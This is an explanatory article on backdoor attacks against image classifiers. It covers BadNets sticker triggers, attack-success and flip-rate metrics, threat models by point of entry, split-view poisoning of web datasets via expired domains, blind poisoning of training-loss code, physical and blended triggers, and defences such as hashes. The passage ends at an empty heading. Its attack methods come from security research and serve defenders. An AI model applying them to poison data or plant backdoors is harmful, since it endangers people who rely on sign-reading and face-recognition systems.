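# Backdoor attacks on the encoder and the fully connected head of image classifiers

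## What is a backdoor in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an adversary plants in the classifier. The backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture carries a particular mark or alteration (the trigger), it returns a label that the adversary chose in advance (the target class). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea to the research literature in *BadNets*, where they trained a network to label stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was on them.

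### Encoder and head

Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, and for this subject it helps to cut the network in two. The encoder takes the image x, a grid of pixel values, and turns it into a list of numbers z, the feature vector. The head takes z and returns one score for each class. In the simplest case the head is a single fully connected layer, so that every number in z contributes to every score:

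score of class c = w_c·z + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights, one for each feature in z. The dot product w_c·z multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b_c is the bias of class c. The classifier returns the class with the highest score. The head receives only z, so two images with the same z get the same label, even if they look different to a person.

The encoder and the head often come from different people. Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so a large laboratory usually does this first stage, called pretraining, once on a broad collection of images, and others reuse the result. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter encoder at Meta on images without human labels, then compressed it into a family of smaller encoders that others can use off the shelf.

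Suppose a small firm wants to sort dashboard-camera pictures into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. It has a few thousand labelled photographs and no budget for pretraining, so it downloads an encoder. The cheapest option is to leave the encoder's weights unchanged (a frozen encoder) and train only a head on top. If that head is one linear layer, it is called a linear probe. If the feature vector z has 1,000 numbers, the firm has to learn three lists of 1,000 weights and three biases, or 3,003 numbers in all. *CanViT* (2026) computed the feature vectors for its probes once, stored them on disk, and trained on them without running the encoder again.

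A head on a frozen encoder can also be larger. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head with several layers and about 2.1 million trainable parameters on top of the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder.

The firm's other option is full fine-tuning, which continues training the weights of both the encoder and the head. This takes more computation and may or may not give better results. In the medical-imaging experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing took the least computation but performed worst, with a validation AUC of 59.5% (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and guessing gives 50%). However, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues that full fine-tuning from a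 poorly initialised head can damage good features and increase the error on images unlike the training set.

Both practices are therefore in use, sometimes in forms that don't look like a linear probe. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers systems that keep the image encoder frozen and produce the sign's name as text. It also includes a baseline that uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to compare z with a text vector for each class name and pick the closest. This amounts to a linear head whose weights w_c are the text vectors.

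### The two conditions

Write f for the classifier, T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, y for the correct label and t for the target class. A backdoored classifier meets two conditions:

- On images without the trigger, f(x) = y about as often as for an honestly trained classifier.
- On images with the trigger, f(T(x)) = t, whatever the image really shows.

Gu and colleagues tied the condition on clean images to how a customer would check a model. The customer keeps back a set of labelled validation images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches some threshold. A backdoored model has to reach that threshold too. It can do so because the validation images do not contain the trigger, which means that accuracy on them does not measure how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

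Some backdoors have no single target class. Gu and colleagues also trained a digit classifier that labeled every triggered digit as the next digit, and a sign classifier that gave triggered signs a random wrong label. Most later work on images uses one target class for all triggered inputs.

Gu and colleagues' street-sign experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The network had an encoder of convolutional layers, which extracted features, and a head of three fully connected layers, which classified them. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted the trigger onto copies of stop-sign training pictures, changed the labels on those copies to speed limit, and added them to the training set.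 They then trained the network as usual, without altering its architecture.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Each backdoor worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, and with the flower it did not fall at all. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, by 12 percentage points with the bomb. A customer who could compare the network with an otherwise identical one without the backdoor might have noticed this. The firm in the example above has no such network, and would probably attribute 76% accuracy on one class to the class being hard or to too little data.

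Gu and colleagues then put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a trigger learned from digitally edited pictures can also work as a physical object.

The street-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning: the adversary adds the trigger to some training images and also changes their labels. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) defines clean-label poisoning as adding the trigger but leaving the correct labels in place. Checking the training set for wrong labels can therefore expose a dirty-label attack but not a clean-label one. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), clean-label attacks usually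 need more poisoned examples but make a more realistic assumption, since an outsider who can contribute images often can't control their labels.

These two terms do not fit every attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines an attack known as FLIP, which changes only labels and leaves every training image as it was collected, so a defender who searches those images for a sticker will find nothing. The false labels also do not all name one class. In one test that aimed to have trucks labelled as deer, the attack changed 1,500 labels, 1,209 of them to "deer".

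An adversary can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or directly by running the training or editing the weights. The trigger can be a sticker or a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse them, and researchers have used stickers to fool sign classifiers in both ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies it. The attacker searches for a change to which the finished model is sensitive and has to use whatever pattern the search produces. In a backdoor attack, the adversary picks the pattern first and gets the model to learn it, so the pattern can be as simple as a plain yellow square. Gu and colleagues compared adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious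 models. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker must control, which is only the test input for adversarial examples but both the training data and the test input for backdoor poisoning.

In practice the boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a clean model misclassify many different images. Judged by the model's outputs, such a pattern behaves much like a trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues describe triggers as a special case of the superficial correlations that, according to one influential account, cause adversarial examples. They also cite earlier work on convolutional networks in which adversarial examples made against a backdoored model tended to be classified as the backdoor's target class. So a pattern that flips many images to one class does not by itself prove that anyone tampered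 with the model.

Poisoning can also have aims other than a backdoor. In availability poisoning, the adversary corrupts training data so that the model gets worse on everything, and one simple way to do this is to mislabel many examples. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal this kind of attack because accuracy falls sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for only a few images that the adversary selected in advance, and those images need no trigger. Unlike both, a backdoor is reusable. Anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a new image, and accuracy looks normal until someone does.

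### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and flip rate

Since a backdoor has two conditions, researchers report at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. It means most next to the accuracy of an honest model trained in the same way, and Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, accordingly report the drop between the two. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. For N test images:

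ASR = #{i : f(T(x_i)) = t} / N

where # means "the number of". The trouble with this formula is that some of the test images belong to the target class anyway. Take a test of 1,000 images in two equal classes, a model that is right 96% of the time on each, and a trigger that has no effect at all. The model assigns 480 of the 500 target-class images to the target class, correctly, and 20 of the other 500 by mistake. That makes 500 out of 1,000, an ASR of 50% for an attack that does nothing. With ten equal classes the same useless trigger would score about 10%, and with a hundred classes about 1%, so the distortion is worst where there are few classes. Medical tests with a yes-or-no answer are the obvious case.

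One remedy is to leave out the images that truly belong to the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) both define ASR this way. In the example above, this lowers the ASR from 50% to 4%, and the remaining 4% is the model's ordinary error. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports the same effect in text classifiers, where a model with no backdoor still scored 4.2% on a measure restricted to non-target examples.

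The flip rate removes this residue too. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, define it as

flip rate = #{i : y_i ≠ t, f(x_i) ≠ t, f(T(x_i)) = t} / #{i : y_i ≠ t}

It is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class only when the trigger is present. The useless trigger in the example scores zero.

An attack can appear successful when measured by ASR but ineffective when measured by flip rate. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and made "no tumour" the target. An older method, the Latent Backdoor, reached an ASR of 57.02% with a ResNet-50 encoder, but the trigger changed the model's prediction to "no tumour" for only 1.89% of tumour images. Nearly all of the ASR came from images that the model would have classified as "no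 tumour" without the trigger. Their own attack had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%, so it did work, but less well than its ASR suggested. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs with many more classes, the same attack's ASR and flip rate were closer, at 94.11% and 87.46%.

Published ASR figures are not always comparable because papers calculate them differently. Abad and colleagues add the trigger to every test image and count them all, as Jin and colleagues do in their conventional measure, while others exclude images from the target class. Confidence thresholds can also differ. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which studied face recognition, accepts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, which makes success harder to achieve.

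The BadNets street-sign figures remain fairly high under the stricter measure. Gu and colleagues computed them on stop signs alone, so speed-limit signs don't inflate them. The network backdoored with the yellow-square sticker misread 12.2% of clean stop signs. Even if it mistook all of those for speed-limit signs, the sticker must have changed its prediction to a speed-limit sign for at least 78% of stop signs.

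A high flip rate does not show whether the model learned the trigger or the trigger merely spoils the picture. Testing the same trigger on a clean model, one trained without the backdoor, can distinguish the two. Gu and colleagues did this for the version of their attack with random wrong labels. The yellow square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3% on the same kind of pictures.

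## What access does an adversary need?

An adversary must act twice to use a backdoor. Before the classifier is deployed, they must change something that shapes it, such as its training images, code or weights. Later, they must get the classifier to process an image that contains the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an adversary who controls the model's weights or source code can carry out the first step without controlling the training data.

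### Points of entry

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an adversary knows and can do. The table lists one for each place where an adversary could tamper with an image classifier.

| Point of entry | Must know | Can change | Cannot touch | Who could hold this position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled training images | The classes and what typical images look like | Some of the images and, in dirty-label attacks, their labels | The other images, the training process, the weights | A crowdworker, a data supplier, a user whose uploads become training data |
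| Unlabelled or captioned pretraining data | Which web pages or addresses the dataset draws on | The images at addresses they control | The rest of the dataset, captions that the curators have already recorded, the training process | A website owner, or anyone who buys an expired web domain |
| A published encoder | Roughly what others will use it for | Every weight in the encoder before others download it | The user's labelled images and head | The encoder's developer, someone who uploads an altered copy, an intruder in the publisher's account |
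| A head supplied or fine-tuned by a third party | The encoder and the list of classes | The weights of the head, and in full fine-tuning those of the encoder too | The encoder, if the customer keeps its own frozen copy | A contractor or a cloud training service |
| Training code | The task, the likely architectures and the general kind of image | The code that computes the training loss | The stored training data, the running of the code, the finished model | A contributor to an open-source library, a software vendor, an intruder in the build system |
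| Stored weights of a deployed model | The architecture and the current weights | Any weight in the file | The original training data and training run | An employee or intruder with write access to the file |

The rows on third-party heads and stored weights are based on less research than the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2020) and Vassilev and colleagues describe adversaries who train a model for someone else or modify it directly, but only in general terms.

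The traffic-sign firm from the earlier example can look through its own labelled photographs and ask who took them, but it can't do this for the images used to train the encoder, which may number in the hundreds of millions. Freezing the encoder protects its weights from poisoned photographs in the firm's own collection, but doesn't help if someone tampered with the encoder before the firm downloaded it.

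The table leaves out federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most attacks that directly poison a model's weights assume this arrangement. A firm that trains its own small head on one computer does not face attacks that rely on it.

### Getting the trigger to the model

To use a backdoor, an adversary must get an image containing the trigger to the classifier. Papers often give this step little attention. In their experiments, a script adds the trigger to each test image, so the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on images that already contain it. Outside the laboratory, whether an adversary can deliver such an image depends on where the classifier gets its images.

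To use a digital trigger, the adversary must alter the image file before it reaches the model. This is easy on a website that accepts uploaded photographs, because the adversary can edit the file before uploading it. It is much harder when a camera feeds the classifier directly, because the adversary has to break into the software between them. A physical trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, doesn't require access to that software, but the adversary has to be at the scene or leave the object there, and can't fully control the angle, light or distance.

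Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. None of these cases involved a backdoor, but they show that a deployed face-recognition system receives many images from people who want it to make a mistake.

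Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the term "semantic backdoor" for one whose trigger is a feature that already occurs in ordinary images, such as a car of a rare colour. Because no one has to add the trigger, the adversary needs no access when the classifier is used, but also has less control over when the backdoor activates.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues photographed a single real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as the trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested physical triggers on a larger scale in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 pictures of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects that served as triggers. A trigger appeared in 2,670 of the pictures. The network had to recognise the volunteer in each picture. In their threat model, the adversary could add mislabelled photographs to the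 training set but did not control the training or know the network's architecture.

Wenger and colleagues took three networks that others had pretrained on faces, replaced the last layer of each, and trained only the last two layers. This is close to training a head on a frozen encoder. The table gives the ASR when a quarter of the training images carried the trigger, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten choices of target person.

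| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | 10% (100%) | 10% (100%) | 10% (99%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
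| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

The 10% in the first row is presumably the share of test pictures that really show the target person. Compared with that baseline, six of the seven objects worked very well, although white tape was weaker on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible. That is true of VGG16 and of sunglasses on all three networks, but dot stickers lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by about ten percentage points, which a customer who expected near-perfect recognition of ten people would probably notice.

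Earrings failed because of their position. Wenger and colleagues mapped the regions that the networks relied on and found them mostly on the face, even in the network backdoored with earrings. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving other triggers off the face lowered the ASR, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for a bandana. So an adversary who cannot retrain most of the encoder seems to depend on the features that the encoder already extracts, which are more sensitive to some positions than others.

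The sunglasses and bandana still activated the backdoor when Wenger and colleagues blurred the test images, compressed them or added noise to them, even at levels that visibly reduced clean accuracy. The adversary also did not need photographs of people wearing these objects to poison the training data. In another test, the researchers pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto the training images, and people wearing the real objects still activated the backdoor.

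The main limitation is the share of training images the adversary must control. Wenger and colleagues needed 15–25%, which would be 450 to 750 images for a firm with 3,000 photographs. They also tested an adversary who supplied the pictures of only 10 of 75 people and put the trigger in a quarter of those pictures. The target was a public figure whose pictures the adversary did not supply. Four of the six remaining triggers still reached an ASR of 97% or more, while dot stickers reached 85% and white tape 68%. In a smaller test on nine classes of objects, with a smiley-face sticker as the trigger, both ASR and clean accuracy passed 90% once the poisoning rate reached 10%.

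Ten volunteers are too few to predict how a system with thousands of enrolled people would behave, but later researchers have still taken worn triggers seriously. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tests a method for identifying which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activates a compromised network. The method's top five candidates included the right accessory 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

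### Tampering with training images

Whether an outsider can poison labelled images depends on who collects them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider data poisoning infeasible when an organisation generates its own data or takes its pictures with secure cameras. If the traffic-sign firm's own staff took and labelled every photograph, an outsider has no obvious way to poison them. If the firm bought the photographs or paid crowdworkers to collect them, one dishonest supplier could contribute enough photographs for an attack like Wenger and colleagues'.

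Much pretraining data comes from the open web. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and an adversary who buys an expired domain chooses which images appear at its addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets different images from those the curators saw.

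Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning. They calculate that for $60 a year, an adversary could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its roughly 408 million captioned images. New datasets were also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

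The attack affects only people who download the images after the adversary buys the domain. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of images, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned.

To test what an adversary could do with this access, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The adversary in this test could not change the captions, so they had to replace images whose captions already suited the attack. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter mark a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

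Both tests used targeted poisoning without a trigger. Earlier work cited by Carlini and colleagues poisoned captioned datasets of 3 million images, and the adversary could write the captions too. The study by Carlini and colleagues therefore shows that the access is cheap, but not how well a reusable trigger would work at this scale when the adversary can't change the captions. An encoder that learns from images alone, such as DINOv3, has no captions to exploit.

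A second method in the paper, frontrunning, targets datasets built from copies of a website that are made on a predictable schedule. Wikipedia's moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if an adversary edits a page just before it is copied, the edit stays in that copy permanently. The method mainly affects text datasets, though some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

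A fairly simple remedy for split-view poisoning is for curators to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so that downloaders can reject files that don't match. Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study, and six adopted the recommended checks. However, three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Strict checking also rejects images that a website has only resized or re-encoded, which gives curators a reason not to require it. The prices date from 2023, and the domains on sale have presumably changed since.

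### Tampering with the training code

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the adversary only needs to change the code that computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this number. The adversary knows the task and the general kind of image, but never sees the training images, the training run or the resulting weights, which is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind.

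The altered code works on whatever images the victim feeds in. It copies some of them in memory, adds the trigger to the copies and labels them with the target class. It then computes two losses and combines them:

ℓ = λ1·ℓ_clean + λ2·ℓ_trigger

Here ℓ_clean is the ordinary loss on the victim's images, ℓ_trigger is the loss on the triggered copies, and λ1 and λ2 are their weights. The rest of the training program runs as usual and reduces ℓ, so the model learns both tasks. No poisoned image reaches the stored training set, so inspecting the dataset cannot expose the attack.

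The difficulty lies in choosing λ1 and λ2. If λ2 is too large, clean accuracy falls, and if it is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor. An adversary who controlled the training could try several values, but a blind one can't. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code calculate the values during training. For each loss, it computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change. It then looks for the values that minimise

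‖λ1·∇ℓ_clean + λ2·∇ℓ_trigger‖², with λ1 + λ2 = 1 and neither below zero

A small step against this combined gradient reduces both losses whenever any small step can. The method comes from research on training one model for several conflicting goals and is not specific to backdoors.

They tested the attack on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with "hen" as the target class. A network trained from scratch had 65.3% accuracy on clean images, both with and without a backdoor triggered by a nine-pixel pattern. A pretrained network with 69.1% accuracy kept that accuracy after fine-tuning with the nine-pixel trigger. Its accuracy fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a physical one, a toy they photographed at a zoo. In all four cases, the backdoored network classified 99% of triggered images as hens, up from 0%.

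The backdoor can also switch the network to a different task, rather than make it return one fixed class. In another experiment, a network that counted the faces in a picture identified people instead when a particular pixel was off. It recognised four chosen individuals with 62% accuracy, while its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

Machine-learning projects rely heavily on outside code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point to attacks on other software in which intruders compromised shared code. When they looked at three popular machine-learning libraries in 2020, the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. However, malicious code of this sort is readable, and a careful reviewer can find it. It also slows training and uses more memory, although a user would need to know the normal speed and memory use to notice.

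If the user freezes the encoder and trains the head on saved feature vectors, the code that computes the loss receives only those vectors and has no image to which it could add a trigger. An adversary would also have to compromise the code that computes the features, or find a change to the vectors that reproduces a real trigger's effect on them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test this setup in their ImageNet experiments.

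### Downloaded models, outside contractors and stored weights

An adversary who publishes an encoder controls all its weights and needs no contact with its users. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a supply-chain risk because developers routinely build on third-party models. Attacks such as BadEncoder are designed to make the backdoor carry over to classifiers that the adversary never sees.

The malicious models that researchers have found in public repositories contained malicious code, which is a different problem from backdoored weights. Some file formats for saved models can hold code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. It can give an attacker control of the computer without affecting the classifier's predictions. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code cannot detect it.

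*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, a large public repository. The scanner flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran commands on the user's operating system, and others opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the machine remotely. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four malware samples from real models. One also opened a reverse shell, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report.

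These findings make part of the threat more plausible, because they show that people upload tampered models to public repositories, where others can download them for a time. But they don't include an estimate of how many encoders have backdoored weights, and the number could be zero. Hashes are also of limited use, because a matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly.

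A contractor who trains the head is in a strong position to plant a backdoor because the customer usually judges the work by its clean accuracy. If the customer insists on using its own frozen copy of the encoder, the contractor can alter only the head, but some attacks change only the last layer. Unlike anonymous uploaders, contractors are known to the customer and bound by a contract, which probably deters some of them.

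The last kind of adversary can overwrite the weights of a classifier already in use. They don't need the original training images. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that derives a trigger from the trained network and then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. But an intruder with this much access could often replace the whole model or alter its output directly, so a backdoor makes sense mainly if the system has to appear normal for a long time. The owner can also defend well against this attack by comparing the hash of the file in use with that of the approved version.

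### Documented cases and official guidance

Neither Vassilev and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues report a targeted backdoor in a deployed vision product. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and misleading ransomware samples that someone submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service. None of these systems was an image classifier, and all of them kept learning from new data after release. Outsiders could therefore supply training data to the deployed systems, which is not possible with a classifier whose weights are fixed at release.

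Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, the only such domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains and found none that looked malicious.

These two sources are limited evidence for a negative answer. Neither is a systematic search of incident databases or news reports, so a documented case may exist elsewhere. A successful backdoor could also have gone unnoticed.

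In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance warns of both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

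Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders check them. They consider ordinary software scanning useful but insufficient for models, since it can't detect a backdoor in the weights. They call designing models that withstand this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. In the meantime, they advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and to limit the harm an attacker could do by controlling its outputs. The traffic-sign firm could, for example, check a detected speed limit against a map before a car acts on it.

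## How is a trigger blended into an image?

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each number usually runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). To blend a trigger into a picture, an adversary takes a second image of the same size and computes a weighted average of the two at every position:

x' = (1 − α)·x + α·t

Here x is the original value, t is the trigger's value at the same position, and α is the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. For a pixel with x = 100, t = 250 and α = 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. With α = 0 the image is unchanged, and with α = 1 only the trigger remains.

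Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change:

x' − x = α·(t − x)

The change to each pixel depends on the picture as well as the trigger. With α = 0.2, a trigger value of 250 raises a black pixel by 50 and a pixel of 100 by 30, but doesn't change a pixel that is already 250. Blending also multiplies the picture's own contrast by 1 − α. With the same α and trigger value, neighbouring pixels of 100 and 200 become 130 and 210, so the difference between them falls from 100 to 80. A viewer may therefore notice that the picture looks washed out without being able to make out the trigger.

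An adversary can also restrict the trigger to part of the picture with a mask m, which is 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere:

x' = (1 − α·m)·x + α·m·t

The yellow square in BadNets is a blend with α = 1 inside a small mask, so it completely replaces the pixels there and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A faint blend over the whole image instead changes every pixel slightly.

### Blended triggers in face recognition

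*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used these formulas to attack face recognition. The dataset had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The adversary knew neither the network nor the other training images, and could only add a few images labelled as the target person. Chen and colleagues blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into these images and trained the network from scratch.

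They used one blend ratio for the training images and often a higher one for the test images. They reasoned that the trigger should be faint in the training set, which someone might look through, but that a stronger trigger works better once the system is in use. The table gives some of the results. A network trained without poisoned images had a clean accuracy of 97.83%.

| Pattern | α in training | Poisoned images | ASR at α = 0.1 in use | ASR at α = 0.2 in use | ASR at α = 0.5 in use | Clean accuracy |
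| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported | 97.26% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | not reported | 97.13% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% | 97.72% |

The main result is an ASR of 97.43% from 115 poisoned images, about 0.02% of the dataset, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But it depends on setting α = 0.5 when the attack is used, which makes the trigger half of the blended image. With α = 0.2 in both training and use, the same 115 images gave an ASR of only 53.74%. An attacker who uploads a file to an unattended system may not care how it looks, but a person checking the uploads would probably reject a face blended equally with noise.

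The poisoned images made up 0.02% of the dataset but a much larger share of the target person's pictures. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so 115 added images would make up roughly a fifth of that person's total. A curator who checked one person at a time would be much more likely to find the poisoned images than one who sampled the whole dataset.

Judging from sample pictures, Chen and colleagues found that at α = 0.2 Hello Kitty was clearly visible as a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice. Hello Kitty also worked at a far lower blend ratio in training. At α = 0.02, no pixel value can change by more than about 5, yet 115 such images were enough for an ASR of 83% when the trigger was blended more strongly at test time. Overlaying other patterns never activated the backdoor.

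Chen and colleagues tested the masked formula with pictures of glasses. They blended the glasses into the training images at α = 0.2 and into the test images at α = 1. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number gave only 7.25%, and it took about ten times as many images to reach a similar ASR. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

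In another test, they left a pretrained face encoder unchanged and trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The random pattern needed 11 images to reach 99.86%, again with α = 0.5 at test time, while Hello Kitty needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%. A pretrained encoder can therefore make one trigger harder to plant and another easier, presumably because its features respond to some patterns more than others.

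The attack with the fewest poisoned images used five, each a copy of the same face photograph with slight noise added. The photograph was the trigger. The attack succeeded in all ten trials, but only on that photograph and near copies of it, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to an attack whose trigger anyone can add to any picture.

### Trigger size and poisoning rate

An adversary with an opaque patch can make it larger or put it on more training images. Abad and colleagues compared the two options by training more than 10,000 backdoored networks. They used square patches whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. They started from pretrained networks and froze most of the weights.

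Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size affects the ASR more than the poisoning rate does. In one comparison, they added a black square to the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Enlarging the square's sides from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR of a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. A higher poisoning rate could raise the ASR a lot with small patches, but it made almost no difference with large ones. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the patch's area and the poisoning rate both varied fourfold. However, even the largest patch covered only 0.64% of the image, and they did not test blends or different opacities. Their finding may not hold for a trigger that covers the whole image.

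No colour or position was best in every experiment. On handwritten digits, which have black backgrounds, black squares in the corners had a low attack success rate because blending barely changed the image. The change to a pixel is α·(t − x), which is close to zero when the trigger value t and the image value x are both close to zero, even if the patch is opaque. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, corner patches mostly failed while patches in the middle worked.

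Fainter triggers needed more poisoned images. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and WaNet bends the image slightly. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the best attack success rate (ASR) was 99% for patches, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) includes blends in a similar comparison, using ResNet18 networks trained on four datasets. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a patch reached 86.7% to 100% and a blend reached 73.5% to 94.8%. At 5%, both exceeded 98% on every dataset, so blending seems to be a disadvantage mainly when the adversary controls few images.

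### Warps, reflections and other changes

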